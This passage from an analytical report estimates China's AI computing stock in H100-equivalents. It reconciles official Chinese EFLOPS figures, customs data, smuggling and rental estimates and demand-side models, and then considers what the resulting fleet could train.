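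The Act's largest practical effect might be inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on 4 December that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese firms towards American ones. An estimator should therefore watch for leases that move from Johor to Texas, because such moves would leave the total unchanged.

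Supporters of cloud controls argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow the rental of its computing power. Opponents reply that Washington can use this leverage only once, that American agencies learn something from Chinese workloads on American clouds, and that data centres abroad may switch to Chinese chips. The effect of such controls would depend heavily on how easily Chinese firms could replace what they rent. Replacing a million H100e would take about fourteen months of Huawei's output at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, and Huawei already can't meet demand at home.

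China's government objected on 17 November. The Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended both steps for a year.

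## China's official computing-power figures

The Chinese government's published totals for computing power appear to cover only machines in mainland China, which would leave out the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The latest total for "intelligent" computing power, the kind used for AI, was 2,592 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) at the end of September 2026. Officials often don't say how many bits represent each number in those calculations, and the total means little without that detail.

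### Who counts, and how

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, announces a computing-power figure about once a quarter. The National Data Administration (NDA), which oversees data policy, gives others in speeches and an annual report. Much of the published method comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT.

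CAICT (2025), in *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书*, its yearly "blue book" on computing power, uses three categories. General computing power comes from ordinary servers, intelligent computing power from servers with AI accelerators, and supercomputing power from the large machines that research centres run. CAICT estimates intelligent computing power from six years of sales:

sum over six years of (AI servers shipped that year × average computing power of that year's servers)

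For the end of 2023, CAICT's blue book estimates 289 EFLOPS from 1.14 million AI servers, 140 from general servers and 5 from supercomputers, for a total of about 435 EFLOPS. It also cites MIIT's total for the same date, which is only 230 EFLOPS. MIIT counts data-centre infrastructure, while CAICT counts equipment that manufacturers have shipped, wherever it ended up. Both totals measure 32-bit performance, so the gap comes from coverage.

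### The jump in early 2025

MIIT reported 280 EFLOPS of computing power for the end of 2024, of which 90 were intelligent computing power, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Three months later, its figure for intelligent computing power was 748 EFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). China can't have installed seven times its existing stock of intelligent computing power in one quarter, so MIIT must have changed what it counted.

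The new figure is close to the 725 EFLOPS that IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur gave for the end of 2024, according to 谷 (2025). CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) labels the figure for June 2025 as 16-bit (FP16). The older series seems to have used 32-bit numbers, and an H100 scores about 15 times higher in 16-bit than in 32-bit, so the change of format could explain the whole jump. If officials had instead obtained the old figures by halving 16-bit ratings, the change would explain only a doubling, and wider coverage would have to explain the rest.

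The newspaper also described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the national total, which would make that total about 2,140 EFLOPS. The 35% was probably carried over from the old series. The government's plan, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set that share for 2025, along with a total of more than 300 EFLOPS.

| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Published by |
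|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 748 | MIIT |
| End of June 2025 | 788 | CAICT |
| End of September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | MIIT |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT |

The December figure comes from the NDA's annual report, as summarised in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A speech on the NDA's website gives the same number. World Internet Conference (2026) labels the March 2026 figure as 16-bit. The June figure is from Lin and Zhang's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The September figure is from IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026), which also gives growth of 146%, which implies 1,054 a year earlier.

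The two agencies seem to use the same data series. The NDA announced 780 EFLOPS in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), close to CAICT's 788. MIIT's stated growth of 177% to June 2026 also implies a starting figure of 789, so the June 2026 figure is almost certainly 16-bit too.

### Converting EFLOPS into H100s

Depending on the number format, the same 1,590 EFLOPS can stand for very different numbers of chips.

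| Format | H100 rating (trillion operations per second) | H100s in 1,590 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 47 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.61 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 800,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 400,000 |

The 64-bit and 32-bit results are absurd, since they exceed the 20 million H100e that the leading designers had sold worldwide. At 16 bits an H100 delivers about 1 PFLOPS, a thousandth of an EFLOPS:

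1,590,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

The same division gives 1.90 million H100e for March 2026 and 2.62 million for September. H100e is based on 8-bit ratings, but 16-bit ratings give the same result for any chip whose 8-bit rating is double its 16-bit rating, as with the H100 and H20.

The official figures are labeled 16-bit, but it is unclear from the label whether they use dense or sparse ratings. If half of the official total came from Nvidia chips counted at their sparse ratings, which are double the dense ones, using dense ratings instead would reduce the 1.61 million figure to about 1.2 million.

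### Testing the 1.6 million

CAICT's method counts weak servers as well as strong ones and keeps each in the total for six years. An AI server from 2020 with a few small cards for running models still counted in 2025. Including these machines is reasonable because they do useful work, but few could take part in a large training run. Phones, cameras and other personal or embedded devices are probably excluded, since an earlier edition of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* covers only servers. Small data centres near users are probably included, since GMT8 Press reports that MIIT describes a layout of "hub-region-edge" sites.

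CAICT also leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so its total should not include the H200s stored in Hong Kong. It is less clear whether the total includes smuggled chips. Shipment data would mostly miss them, but a data centre that reports its total capacity might include them without naming the model.

China's official computing power rose by about 536 EFLOPS between September and December 2025, or roughly 540,000 H100e. This is suspicious because Huawei's output for the whole year was about 530,000 H100e. Some of the increase probably came from data centres that officials had not counted before, so quarterly changes in this series are not a reliable measure of chip deliveries.

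Direct monitoring covers only part of the total. In December 2025 the NDA could monitor 857 EFLOPS (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), which is 54% of the 1,590 EFLOPS it later published for that month. Officials must have estimated the rest or taken it from other reports. In April 2026 MIIT said it would extend automated monitoring everywhere (etnet, 2026, *工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定*).

Local government reports are a likely source of error, because officials benefit from reporting large numbers. CAICT ranks provinces on their computing power, and the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) advertises the province's second place in one such index. According to China Daily (2026), Guizhou, a poorer province that has specialised in data centres, announced that it had nearly tripled its computing power in 2025 to 150 EFLOPS and set a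 target of 190 EFLOPS for 2026. Shenzhen's published figure of 62 EFLOPS includes capacity still under construction.

Local totals can also overlap. Wuxi runs a platform that pools 3,555 PFLOPS, 524 of them outside the city, and Shanghai's platform includes capacity from Xinjiang and Hunan. If both the host and the platform reported these machines, a national sum would count them twice. Nobody has shown that MIIT adds up local totals this way, and the overlap in Wuxi is tiny compared with the national total.

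Official figures are even less consistent for the eight regional hubs where the government wants data centres to cluster. The NDA said in December 2025 that the hubs held 80% of China's intelligent computing power. CAICT put their intelligent computing power at about 174 EFLOPS as of March 2025, which was 23% of the national total of 748 EFLOPS. The 174 EFLOPS figure may still have been in 32-bit, or "hub" may have meant a small designated zone in one count and a whole region in the other. Either way, it is unsafe to combine figures from different official tables.

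A forecast by IDC and Inspur provides a partial check on the official figures. It puts China's intelligent computing power at 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS in 2025, or 1.39 million H100e, which is 14% below the official figure. Inspur sells AI servers and benefits from expectations of rising demand, so it has little reason to undercount. MIIT's September 2026 figure already exceeds the forecast for the whole year.

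The official figure for the end of 2025 seems equivalent to 1.2 million to 1.6 million H100e. The March 2026 figure of 1.9 million is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but the match is partly coincidental because the two counts include different chips.

### The TOP500 and other comparisons

In April 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the computing power of the country's machines on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, by 陳, repeats the report and mentions experts who suspect a hidden "dark pool" of computing power.

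The division is right, but the two numbers measure different things. The TOP500 uses a test in 64-bit numbers, and an H100 is about 29 times slower at those than at 16-bit ones:

1,882 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.31 EFLOPS of Chinese machines on the list

1,882 × 34 ÷ 989 ≈ 65 EFLOPS if all the AI chips were H100s working in 64-bit

65 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 210

The format accounts for most of the 6,000, and the list's coverage explains the rest. Owners choose whether to enter a machine, and cloud companies have little reason to stop serving customers to run the test. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, also points out that China no longer submits details of its most advanced machines. The story is right that the list understates Chinese supercomputing, but the list was never an estimate of AI capacity. Ordinary commercial data centres can account for the difference without a dark pool.

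Some press coverage has adjusted the official number down to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS. This can't be 16-bit computing power, because it would equal at most about 230,000 H100e, half of what Nvidia and AMD sold to China legally. It is plausible as 32-bit computing power, since converting the official 1,882 EFLOPS from 16-bit to 32-bit at the H100's ratings gives 1,882 × 67 ÷ 989 ≈ 127 EFLOPS. Comparing that result with 16-bit figures for American companies makes China look about 15 times weaker than it is.

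*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar mistake. It compares China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS with 2.21 million H100s in American AI laboratories and finds that the laboratories have 30 times as much computing power. It counts each H100 at 4 PFLOPS, the chip's sparse 8-bit rating, but the Chinese target belongs to the older 32-bit series, which also covers ordinary servers. In 32-bit, the same H100s would deliver only about 148 EFLOPS, half the target. The report also counts 14.3 million American accelerators against 4.6 million Chinese ones, which ignores differences in chip performance but avoids mixing formats.

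### Idle state-built centres

Many Chinese cities have built AI computing centres, and some lack customers. In a November 2025 study, CAICT says that usage varies widely and singles out centres led by local governments or state-owned investment companies. It describes a tendency to put construction before operation and urges officials to prevent a rush to build low-quality duplicates.

Published usage figures measure different things. According to CAICT's blue book, nearly 60% of data-centre racks were in use at the end of 2023. Empty racks hold no chips, so it would be wrong to cut the EFLOPS total by 40% to account for them. Some centres, including one in Ningbo and a small one in Lichuan, Hubei, report that customers use more than 80% of their capacity, but CAICT chose them as success stories. CAICT's study also describes training runs that reach 40% to 50% of a cluster's peak speed as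 good. Busy clusters everywhere lose speed this way, so this figure does not show how many clusters are idle.

Sales through Wuxi's platform are a rough sign of weak demand. It had served 17 companies for 24 million yuan, or about $3.3 million. If its 3,555 PFLOPS are measured at 16-bit precision, they equal about 3,600 H100s, and at $3.20 an hour per chip, $3.3 million would rent them all for about 12 days. Chinese rents may be lower, and owners can sell capacity outside the platform, so much of the capacity may have been in use.

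Local subsidies also suggest that supply exceeds demand. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, claims 125 EFLOPS and sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers that help users pay for computing, according to 廉 (2026).

The idle centres are too small to change the national total much. CAICT describes a typical local centre as having around 100 PFLOPS, about as much as 100 H100s. Even 500 idle centres of that size would total 50 EFLOPS, or 3% of the national figure for the end of 2025. Large sites matter far more. One China Mobile centre in Harbin has 6.93 EFLOPS, and by September 2026 China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Some of those may be underused too, but nobody publishes usage by site.

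The government is trying to connect spare capacity with users through national platforms. One run under MIIT had pooled 362 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, 14% of the national figure, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展*. The NDA's platform could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, 7% of the total. The rest was not necessarily idle, since companies such as Alibaba do not need a government platform to find work for their own machines. An estimate of the stock should include idle chips, because their owners could switch them on, but an estimate of effective compute should leave them out.

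## Adding the sources into one national total

China's official figures convert to between 1.2 million and 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, but they cover only the mainland and may miss most of the smuggled chips. Adding the estimates for each source gives a total that includes smuggled and rented chips. The table uses the four medians from ChinaTalk and adds Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

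| Source of chips | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Location | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 | Mainland China | Good: company accounts, with estimated prices |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 | Mainland China | Fair: counts of dies, memory and shipments, with partly guessed chip speeds |
| Smuggled chips, lower estimate | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 | Mainland China | Poor: a few court cases and press interviews |
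| Smuggled chips, higher estimate | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1.6 | Mainland China | Poor: the same kinds of evidence |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 | Outside China | Poor: press reports, tenders and an allowance for unknown leases |
| Total with the lower smuggling estimate | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 | Both | Mixed |

The total's date is only approximate because ChinaTalk's counts for some small chipmakers stop in mid-2025, while its figure for rented chips reflects deals known in spring 2026. More than half of the 2.8 million comes from smuggled and rented chips, for which the evidence is weakest.

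### How the total grows with its scope

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the same world total of 20 million. Epoch AI counted only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly, and widening that scope step by step accounts for the difference.

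| Chips included | Million H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 | 6% |
| Also nine other Chinese chipmakers | 1.37 | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 to 2.03 | 9% to 10% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.85 to 3.05 | 14% to 15% |

The estimators roughly agree that China held 1.8 million to 2 million H100e on its own soil, since their dispute over smuggling changes that total by about 200,000 H100e, or 11%. Epoch AI also describes its 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million. Including rented chips raises the total by more than half. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100e.

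China's share also depends on which world total is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and 1.8 million would be at most 12% of that.

Scope also explains why published comparisons with the United States vary so much. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That is plausible as a ratio of ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, which is about 13 times China's share of just over 5%, and counting smaller American owners would raise the ratio. The ratio is only about 7 if chips are counted by location. It would be lower still if they were counted by who can use them, because if Chinese firms can use 14% of the world's compute, everybody else combined has at most about six times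 as much.

### A check against customs records

Epoch AI published a different kind of count in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. By this count, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate of 1.8 million to 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 is a similar share, 9% to 10% of the world total.

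The agreement is looser than the percentages suggest, because the customs series runs to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. World sales grew quickly in those six months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, which is about 1.6 times in half a year:

20 million × 1.6 ≈ 32 million H100e worldwide

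32 million × 10% ≈ 3.2 million H100e in China

Adding up the sources gives a lower total for the same date. Chinese chipmakers probably supplied about 570,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, and smugglers between almost nothing and 240,000. China would have had 2.4 million to 2.8 million H100e in June, or 7% to 9% of the world total. Banyan Hill puts China's customs-based share at "less than 10%", so the true gap may be smaller than these figures imply.

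Cheap Nvidia cards could account for part of the difference. IDC counted about 1.7 million Nvidia cards in 2025 beyond those accounted for by H20 sales. Customs records would include many of these cards, but estimates based on sales of major AI chips leave them out. Banyan Hill's figures also show that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip that went to China had about half the computing power of the average chip that went elsewhere.

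Customs records probably also include some smuggled servers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found Chinese import records for servers that Malaysia had not recorded as exports. Adding a separate smuggling estimate to the customs-based share would therefore count some chips twice.

### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk tested its count of chips with a second article, in which Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads need. The two writers worked separately and compared totals only at the end. ChinaTalk's demand estimate starts with 237,000 H100e running around the clock for inference, meaning the use of trained models to answer requests, recommend videos or analyse camera footage. The rest is three steps:

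237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e installed for inference

431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 559,000 H100e

559,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 55% is Corvino's estimate of utilization for installed inference chips, which sit partly idle at night and need spare capacity for sudden peaks. The 20% is meant to cover the whole fleet, including chips in transit, clusters still being set up and hardware waiting between training runs.

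The largest item in the 237,000 is business use of AI models, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino had no Chinese data, so he began with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At those minimum amounts:

(200 × 1 trillion) + (9,000 × 10 billion) = 290 trillion tokens a year

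290 trillion ÷ 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

He then allowed for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American ones. He thinks the Chinese figure could be from 20,000 to 70,000. He adds another 45,000 for surveillance, military-related and industrial AI, and calls this the number he is least sure of.

Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. At his own conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, they would need about 16,000, unless small, efficient models answer them. Dividing by 55% and then by 20% turns each additional H100e of inference work into about nine H100e of fleet, so an extra 15,000 would raise the total by about 136,000.

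For training, Corvino began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and added 50% for likely underreporting. He then raised the total to 298 million H100e-hours a year to account for other developers, failed runs and experiments. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, or 2,336 hours per chip, which gives the 128,000 H100e.

The match with the supply count is weak confirmation, mainly because nobody has measured the 20%. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. That range covers most of the supply-side interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the check could hardly have failed. His figure of about 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average over the whole range. Near 20%, a change of one point moves the total by about 140,000, while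 going from 11% to 10% adds about 500,000.

### Whether the two utilisation rates overlap

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of every chip China has bought that is doing anything at a given moment. Under that definition, the number to divide is the number of chips at work, without the idle ones that the 55% has already added. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, which averages out to about 34,000 H100e at any moment:

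237,000 + 34,000 = 271,000 H100e at work

271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

Dividing 559,000 by 20% therefore counts some idle time twice, for both inference and training. With this corrected, the range from 30% to 10% gives 0.9 million to 2.7 million H100e, which no longer matches the supply count.

Corvino's sum would work if the 20% were the share of chips that owners have put into service, whether busy or idle. But then 2.2 million of the 2.8 million H100e would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, which is hard to believe given how much Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips. It would also conflict with ChinaTalk's supply count, which includes about 1 million H100e of rented chips. Rented chips are usually already in service, yet these alone would be nearly twice the total that the demand estimate has in service.

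The demand estimate is more useful as a floor. If its workloads are right, China needs at least 559,000 H100e in service. The supply count could be too high, but the demand estimate could equally be missing workloads, and Corvino lists unknown uses among his main concerns.

### Recounting by memory bandwidth

Weighting chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed gives more weight to those suited to inference, such as the H20. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 at 3.35 terabytes a second, the H200 at 4.8 and the B200 at 8. Nvidia rates the H20 at 4.0 and the largest A100 at 2.0. Huawei's 910C reaches about 3.2, and the 910B, with half as many memory stacks, about 1.6. Dividing each figure by the H100's gives a second set of weights for the chips in mainland China.

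| Chips in mainland China, end of 2025 | Units | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,786,000 |
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 190,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
| Smuggled chips, lower estimate | 356,000 | 452,000 | 446,000 |
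| Total | 3.5 million | 1.6 million | 3.4 million |

Measuring by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic raises the H20's share from 14% to 52% and more than doubles the total. The table leaves out chips from AMD and the nine smaller Chinese firms. It treats 30% of the chips smuggled in 2025 as B200s and all other smuggled chips as H100s. Rented Blackwells would count for about the same by either measure, because a B200 equals 2.5 H100s in arithmetic and 2.4 in bandwidth. So would Blackwells elsewhere, which means China's share of the world total would be much higher by bandwidth.

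Bandwidth alone overstates the H20's usefulness, however. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many AI-agent requests a chip can serve at once. It assumes each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on arithmetic, memory size and speed, links between chips, and support for short number formats. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, one GB300, a server version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, scores eight times as high as an H200. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for this work.

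Blackwells are scarce in mainland China. On the table's assumptions, they supplied about 160,000 H100e at the end of 2025, around 9% of ChinaTalk's total for the mainland. The index would therefore probably lower China's share of the world total, whereas measuring by bandwidth raises it. But the index ignores software, and a GB300 running the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached only about half the calculated speed.

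A single total also hides differences in what chips can do. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that training a frontier model requires a different kind of computing power from running an existing one. A million H20s could serve many users, but they are a poor substitute for 150,000 H100s in a training cluster, even though both count as 150,000 H100e.

### Omissions, double counting and shared data

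Epoch AI thinks that ignoring failed and retired chips makes little difference worldwide, because sales have grown so fast that most chips are less than two years old. China's stock is somewhat older, since the A100s, A800s and H800s bought before 2024 are still about 12% of the mainland total. If half of the A100s have failed or been retired and 5% of other chips fail each year, the mainland total would fall by about 120,000 H100e, or 6% to 7%. Rented chips need no deduction, because the customer pays for chips that work.

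Installation delays could matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that clusters can take weeks or months to start running after the hardware arrives. If chips take three months to go into service, about 250,000 H100e of the 2025 total were not yet running at the end of the year. Those chips still belong in the stock, but a comparison with workloads should leave them out.

Unsold chips are a smaller problem. Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's inventory out of its sales figures. Estimates of Huawei's output are based on parts, so they could include finished chips still in its warehouses. For 2025, though, IDC's count of Huawei's shipments is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate of its output, so a large unsold stock is unlikely.

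The risk of double counting is greatest for smuggled chips. Epoch AI avoids one overlap by averaging its diversion and resale estimates, which measure the same flow, instead of adding them. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling figure to ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips, as in the 3.05 million total above, creates another overlap. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, about 111,000 H100e, could be in both figures. Counting them only once would lower the total by about 4%.

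ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree on the mainland total partly because they share data. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, and these make up 64% of its mainland total, so any mistake in them would appear in both counts. Revisions to these figures can be large. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, which would be about 64,000 H100e. The current estimate for that year, from You and colleagues, is 180,000 H100e.

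Two checks use data from outside Epoch AI. IDC counts Huawei's shipments through market research, and the official Chinese figure comes from government statistics. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips total 1.37 million H100e, which is in the middle of the official range. We would expect this if officials miss most smuggled chips.

The list of known computing clusters in China is too incomplete to serve as another independent check. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data for China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines remotely.

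Shared errors also affect the width of the range. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million fits the case in which all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, an analyst could square the distance from each median to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the root:

√(0.07² + 0.26² + 0.34² + 0.43²) ≈ 0.6 million below the median

√(0.11² + 0.89² + 0.20² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.2 million above the median

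This gives a range of about 2.2 million to 4.0 million H100e. The true uncertainty is probably between the two ranges, because the smuggling and rental estimates both depend on the same kind of journalism. China's share of the world total may be a little less uncertain than its stock. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, for example, the figures for China's legal imports and the world total would both be too high.

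### The total in late 2026

ChinaTalk's total is now out of date. The next table adds up what each source probably contributed inside China during 2026, in H100e. No research group has published this total. It is calculated from other people's estimates, with assumptions where those have gaps.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 540,000 | 750,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 150,000 | 200,000 | 270,000 |
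| H200s delivered to the mainland | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 50,000 | 240,000 | 480,000 |
| Total added in 2026 | 770,000 | 1.24 million | 1.7 million |

The high figure for Huawei is Epoch AI's estimate, and the low figure assumes late deliveries and less memory. The figures for other Chinese chipmakers are extrapolated from their first-half shipments to the full year. The smuggling range runs from about a tenth of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate to the whole estimate. The middle value, half of that estimate, is an assumption.

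Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a much lower IFP forecast for Huawei of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like a B200. But IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped about 575,000 cards in the first half of the year alone. Even if all of them were 950PRs, its weakest current model at 0.51 H100e each, they would add up to about 290,000 H100e. The IFP range therefore looks too low.

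Starting from 1.9 million H100e, the middle case gives about 3.1 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, before deducting failed chips. The low and high cases give 2.7 million and 3.6 million, but this range understates the uncertainty because the starting point could also be wrong. MIIT's figure for the end of September converts to 2.6 million, slightly below the 2.8 million that the middle case implies for that date.

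Rented chips are harder to update because demand was growing until the November rule took effect, and some operators may have ended leases since then. Keeping ChinaTalk's spring figure of 1.03 million gives a total of about 4.1 million H100e. Adding the low end of ChinaTalk's interval for rented chips to the low case, and the high end to the high case, gives a range of 3.3 million to 5.4 million.

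China's share of the world total has probably fallen even though its stock has grown by almost half. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 sales would add about 30 million H100e, bringing the world total to about 50 million. The 4.1 million that Chinese firms can use would then be about 8% of the total, down from 14% at the end of 2025.

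The demand estimate fits the new total poorly. ChinaTalk modelled inference work in China growing by a factor of 2, 5 or 10 during 2026, and got fleets of about 5 million, 11 million and 22 million H100e. Worldwide token use had been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese use grew that fast and each chip served no more tokens than before, Chinese firms would now need about 2.3 million H100e in service. That is more than half of a 4.1 million fleet, and would require them to have put far more than 20% of their chips into service.

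## What this fleet can train

A developer trains a large model on one group of chips that work together for weeks or months, so the national total is a poor guide to how large a model any single Chinese developer can train. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common yardstick is 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model to the government.

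A cluster's output is its peak speed multiplied by the share of that peak it reaches and by the time it runs. The usual convention takes the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second. At 30% of peak, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) give

100,000 × 989 trillion × 30% × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

100,000 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 43,000 H100e for a run of 10^26

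The 30% is an assumption. CAICT describes 40% to 50% of peak as good, but failures and restarts lower the average over a whole run.

By the middle estimate, mainland China will have about 3.1 million H100e at the end of 2026. In theory, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would need only 1.4% of that stock. Estimates of the compute used to train three leading Chinese models of 2026 range from 1 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 operations, at most a quarter of the 10^26 run.

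### Why the national total overstates training capacity

In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for 100 training runs of 10^26 operations each. But it thought they were not enough to train a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, serving users took up much of their capacity, and large Huawei clusters had reached only a small share of their peak speed. Chinese state media call the crowd of developers the "Hundred Model War", and Baidu's chief executive has warned that China has too many large language models.

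ChinaTalk estimates that five large companies, ten mid-sized laboratories and five state or military-linked bodies need a combined 128,000 H100e for training. If the five large companies divided all of it equally, each would have about 26,000, well short of 43,000. The estimate is probably too low for 2026, because ChinaTalk based it on a 2024 DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's newest model took about three times as many operations to train.

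Owners can't easily pool different brands of chips either, because Huawei, Cambricon and the others use different software, links and number formats. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Chips from the smaller brands can still run experiments and serve users, which leaves large groups of identical chips free for the main training run.

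In ChinaTalk's demand estimate, 77% of the chips in service are used to answer users' requests. Chinese firms also tend to save Nvidia chips for training and use Ascends for everything else, as ByteDance and Tencent told reporters they planned to do.

Some of the remaining chips are poorly suited to large training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 290,000 H20s. The 950PR, which supplies 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, is designed for prompt processing.

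Excluding the H20s (0.22 million H100e), the 950PRs (up to 0.38 million) and the nine smaller Chinese chipmakers' cards (about 0.4 million) leaves roughly 2.1 million H100e. If serving users' requests takes 77% of that too, about 480,000 H100e remain for training, or eleven clusters of 43,000. Owners probably use their best chips for training, which would raise the figure. But the figure assumes that every chip is installed, and it overstates the Ascends, which train less well than their H100e ratings imply. Chinese companies can add to this capacity by training on chips they rent abroad.

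### What Ascend chips lose in training

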